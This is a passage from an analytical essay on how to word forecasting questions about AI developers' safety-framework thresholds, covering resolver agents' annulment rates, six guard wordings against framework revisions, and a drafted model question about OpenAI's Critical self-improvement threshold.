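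The comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The interval around its estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus figure. Its questions were also open for about three months at most, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. In a separate review of 149 questions, outside forecasters rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. None of the twelve topics in the set is AI. The 2025 survey's organisers annulled one of four framework questions, which is a higher rate but from a tiny sample.

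All three failures in the sample of 100 came from missing data. A government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the required figure. The system's instructions cover this kind of failure. They advise against relying on a one-off report that may never appear, and they include a check for whether a named variable might change before the question resolves. A risk level in a voluntary framework would probably fail that check.

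The agents that resolved the questions annulled only five of the 1,499. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, and all five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which settled disagreements. The system annulled only one of the three questions that the expert found should be annulled. Forecasters who expect an automated resolver should therefore put less weight on annulment. If the agent treats a missing report as a No, they should enter the probability that counts silence as a No.

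### Six wordings and how they fail

Question writers can guard against revisions in several ways, and each has a weakness.

| Wording | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Ties the question to one dated text | The developer stops testing against that text |
| Successor clause | Sets out what counts after a rewrite | The old threshold has several successors, or none |
| Latest version | Follows whatever text is in force | The developer changes the event after people have forecast it |
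| Named fallback resolver | Gives doubtful cases to one person | Traders have to forecast that person's opinion |
| Separate questions for finding and safeguard | Keeps a precaution from blurring the answer | It divides a small group of forecasters, and a dropped category can end both questions |
| Archived text | Preserves the exact threshold | It supplies a definition but no finding |

The markets tied to the 2023 frameworks could still be resolved after the frameworks were rewritten, but their creators had to decide the outcomes themselves. Successor clauses avoid this if they state how close the new threshold must be to the old one. "Equivalent" is too loose, as in FutureSearch's question on ASL-4, which referred to safeguards that Anthropic had never specified.

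A question that uses the latest version is easy to resolve, but a revision can then change the answer without any change in the models. A trader on the doubling-time market noticed that METR had revised its late-2025 figures upward. That higher starting point would make growth in 2026 look slower and the doubling time look longer. Revising a framework could have a larger effect, because a developer can raise a threshold or remove it altogether, as xAI did in 2025.

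Naming a resolver makes it more likely that someone will rule on the question, but it makes the ruling somewhat less predictable. Metaculus advises writers to leave little room for discretion, and under its *Question Approval Checklist*, resolution should rest on a third party's publication or on the site's administrators. An administrator is less likely than a single creator to disappear or to hold shares. Naming someone also does not oblige them to rule promptly, and the lack of a prompt ruling was the main fault in the survey's handling of its CBRN question.

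Question writers should always include archived text, since doing so takes almost no effort. A link to a saved copy would have let a resolver spot the wrong date in the background to Metaculus's ASL-4 question. Bosse and colleagues describe a similar benefit for a question involving a US transport department web page. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see what the page had contained during the question's period, while Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, saw a recent "last updated" date and stopped there.

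### A model question

The draft below combines these protections for a threshold that no OpenAI model had reached by early December 2026.

> Will OpenAI report, between 1 January and 31 March 2027 (UTC), that one of its models meets the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement? The threshold is the one in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Its full text appears below, with a link to an archived copy. The answer is Yes if OpenAI publishes, between those dates, a statement that a model meets the threshold. Treating a model as Critical as a precaution, or being unable to rule Critical out, does not count. Nor does a document that describes the same designation as both a finding and a precaution. If OpenAI renames or rewrites the threshold, a finding under the new text counts if every model that meets the new text would also meet the old one. If OpenAI splits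 the threshold, each part must pass this test separately. If no threshold passes, the resolver annuls the question, unless OpenAI has already published a qualifying statement. If a threshold passes and OpenAI publishes no such statement, the answer is No. [Name] decides doubtful cases, or [second name] if the first is unavailable, and neither may forecast on the question. They rule on any revision within 14 days, and the ruling is final.

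A companion question would use the same dates and ask whether OpenAI will announce that it is applying its Critical safeguards for self-improvement to a model, for any reason. The writer would repost both questions each quarter with the same pinned text.

These rules would have settled the survey's disputed questions sooner. The resolver would have annulled the persuasion question within two weeks of OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite. The CBRN question would have stayed open, because the new biology threshold comes close enough to passing the test in rule 3. ChatGPT agent's precautionary High classification would not have counted, so the question would have resolved No and its companion question Yes. Some forecasters would have disliked that result, but they would have known the rule before forecasting.

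One drawback of the draft is that forecasters still have to think about revisions, though they no longer have to guess what the resolver will do about them. If OpenAI makes the threshold much harder to meet, the question still stands but becomes less likely to resolve Yes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a change, and that it would cut the chance of a report from 40% to 15%. The best forecast is then 32.5% (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15). Annulling the question whenever the threshold becomes harder to meet would spare forecasters this adjustment, but it would also void questions over small changes of wording.

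Comparing the old and new text also takes judgement. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a rewritten description of a "superhuman" research agent is at least as demanding as OpenAI's present one. The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on average, and comparing two thresholds would probably take longer. But the resolver would have to make the comparison only once per revision, and could publish the reasoning while forecasters still had time to react.

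Question writers would also need to decide whether a finding about the whole company should count. The draft requires a finding about a model, so a statement like Anthropic's to investors in November 2026 would not resolve it Yes. A writer who wants such statements to count should replace "one of its models meets" with "it has met, through a model or through its overall rate of progress" before anyone forecasts.
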